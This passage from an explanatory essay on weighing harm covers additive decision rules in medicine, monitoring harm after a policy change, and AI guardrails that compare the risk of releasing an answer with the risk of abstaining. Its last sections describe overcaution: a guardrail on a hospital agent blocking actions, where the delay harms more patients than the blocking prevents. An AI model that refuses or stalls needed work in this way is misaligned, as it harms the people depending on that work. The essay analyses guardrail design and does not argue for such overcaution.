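This answers the charge of incoherence better than the charge that nobody can observe individual harm. Koch and colleagues show that data can identify the expected value of "additive" rules, which add separate scores for the outcome with treatment and the outcome without it. In a choice between two options, a rule is additive only if the gain from treating one harmed and one saved person equals the gain from treating one doomed and one immune person, a condition Sarvet and Stensrud also discuss. If treatment is worth nothing to the doomed and the immune, a harm caused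 and a harm prevented must have equal weight. A rule that differs from the average only by giving more weight to harm doesn't meet this condition, so trial data alone often won't determine what it recommends.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected that the critics would eliminate counterfactual reasoning from decisions about harm. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) replied that the two ways of analysing harm always agree on whether there is harm, and that both sides would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

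In earlier work, they found that adding data on patients who chose their own treatment improves average outcomes exactly when it raises the lower limit on the share harmed. This suggests that both sides have reason to look for a partner condition before arguing about weights. If they find one and can test for it, restricting the measure reduces both total harm and the harm the measure causes. If they can't, a decision-maker who gives extra weight to harm should state the weight and show which decision it leads to at both limits.

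### What to monitor after a change

Even when a restriction works, the resulting harm rates can make it look like a mistake. With the 90% test, 3.9% of people with the measure come to harm, compared with 11.7% of those without it. A manager who saw only these figures might extend the measure to everyone. That would raise the risk for people who currently go without it from 11.7% to 26%, because most of them have the condition.

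Finding out how many of the harmed people had the condition is more useful. In the table of 10,000 people, the test misses 400 people with the condition, and they suffer 120 of the 228 harms among those who get the measure. If their share of the harms rose well above half, the test would probably be missing more people, or the condition would have become more common. Retesting a random sample with a better test could show which had happened.

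The owner should also track total harm, including harm that occurs by other routes or to people the measure never covered. Counting only OxyContin misuse would have made the new pill look like a success. Staff need to look equally hard for harm before and after the change, since better detection afterwards can make a good change look bad.

Where possible, the owner can introduce the change at randomly chosen sites first, which allows a fair comparison with the rest. Deciding beforehand what result would lead the owner to reverse the change makes it harder to explain away a bad result. When the harm is rare, a lack of early incidents is weak evidence of safety. If none of the first 3,000 people are harmed, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

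### When a guardrail's inaction is dangerous

A guardrail on an AI system usually responds to danger by blocking an action or withholding an answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that predicts the probability of a specified harm both if the system releases an answer and if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the answer when releasing it would make the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of risk ÷ (1 − risk), higher than abstaining would by at least a set threshold.

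Comparing the risk of an action with the risk of doing nothing is better than blocking every action above a fixed level of danger. A guardrail with a fixed limit might stop the self-driving car from steering into the fence because that would injure Bob, even though not steering would lead to a worse collision. A guardrail that compared the two risks would let the car steer.

The choice of scale matters here too. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by more than 0.5. It would withhold an answer that raises the risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000 (a log-odds increase of 0.69) but release one that raises it from 10% to 12% (an increase of 0.20), even though the second answer adds 200 times as much risk. Designers may want extra caution about rare catastrophes, but the difference in risk is a better guide for ordinary harms.

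Bengio and colleagues also set a limit on the risk from the whole deployment, since many small increases can add up. They measure that risk against a system that always abstains, and count any reduction below that level as zero. A system that abstained in every emergency would therefore have no excess risk by this measure, no matter how many people were harmed while it did nothing. They acknowledge that their framework assumes abstaining is the cautious option. They say that where abstaining carries risk, the threshold needs separate analysis, and an AI agent needs a cautious default action.

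Such an analysis has to count the harm from delay. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,000 actions by an agent that helps run a hospital. Of these, 100 would have harmed a patient. The other 900 were safe, but 180 of them were urgent, and delaying each of those harmed a patient. The guardrail therefore prevented 100 harms and caused 180. It would break even if 100 of the 900 safe actions, or about 11%, were urgent.

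Urgency is the partner condition, so the hospital has the same five choices. It could exempt urgent actions, if it can recognise them reliably and exempting them doesn't let too many dangerous ones through. It could redesign the guardrail to take a safe temporary action, such as keeping a drip at its last approved rate. It could also pass blocked actions to a nurse, as the handoff tool passed repair tasks to a person, but this helps only if the nurse can respond before the delay causes harm.
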